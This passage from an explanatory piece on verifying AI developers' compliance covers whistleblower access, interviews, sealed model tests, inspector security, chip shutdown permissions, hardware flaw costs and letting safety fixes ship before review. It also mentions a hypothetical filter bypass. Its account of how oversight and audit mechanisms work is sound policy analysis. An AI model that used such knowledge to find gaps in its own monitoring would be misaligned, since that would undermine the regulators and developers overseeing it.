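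An employee can report a false claim only if they know the company made it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting staff read some of what their employer has told the regulator, in confidence. An engineer who read "the filter has run without interruption since March" could object that it was off for a week in May. They also propose anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a company or government cannot easily cut off a potential whistleblower. Staff would report only on a narrow range of subjects, to limit leaks of unrelated secrets.

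California's rules on internal reports cover employees responsible for managing critical risks. They may leave out a technician who switches off a filter or an accountant who sees an unexplained bill for chips. A regulator that wanted better evidence would protect anyone who works on the system, including contractors.

Interviews can reach people who would never come forward on their own. They can also help check loosely worded promises that no chip could measure, such as a promise to take staff concerns seriously. But a small and loyal group can keep a secret, and an honest employee can misremember or exaggerate. A whistleblower's report is best used as a reason to inspect a particular log or machine for records that can confirm or refute it.

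Fewer people may witness violations as AI does more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove this training, but whoever removed it could become a witness.

### The costs of checking

Some of the best evidence is in the weights and the training code, which also contain the developer's most valuable trade secrets. A sealed test limits the exposure by releasing only a narrow answer, such as "pass" or "fail", but this makes it harder for the auditor to notice a problem that the test did not cover. Exploring a model freely, for example by retraining it to reveal hidden abilities, still requires broader access.

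Any broader access creates a security risk. A spy could bribe an inspector who has access to the data centre, and a device that reads traffic between chips could secretly copy it. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides examine such devices, agree on a simple common design and physically limit what they can transmit. They also worry about concentrating power, because some proposed chips would stop working without a regulator's permission, giving whoever controls that permission leverage over other countries or companies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

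Flaws in the chips themselves could be very expensive, because engineers usually cannot repair hardware after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a good reason to have experts attack the security features before a treaty or law depends on them.

Staff time is probably the larger cost in ordinary audits. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing power as the main bottleneck in their sealed tests. Standard contracts and reusable, already inspected software would save each new pair of organisations from starting from scratch. Developers would have to accept less freedom to run their own unusual code, a real drawback for a company whose code is part of its advantage.

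Checks can also delay safety improvements. Suppose an outside evaluator needs three days to test each update, and Larkfield learns on a Monday that attackers can get around its filter. If every change had to pass the test first, customers would use the broken filter until Thursday. The rules should let Larkfield install the repair at once, log its hash and have the evaluator test it by a fixed date. An update that gives the model new abilities can wait three days for the test.
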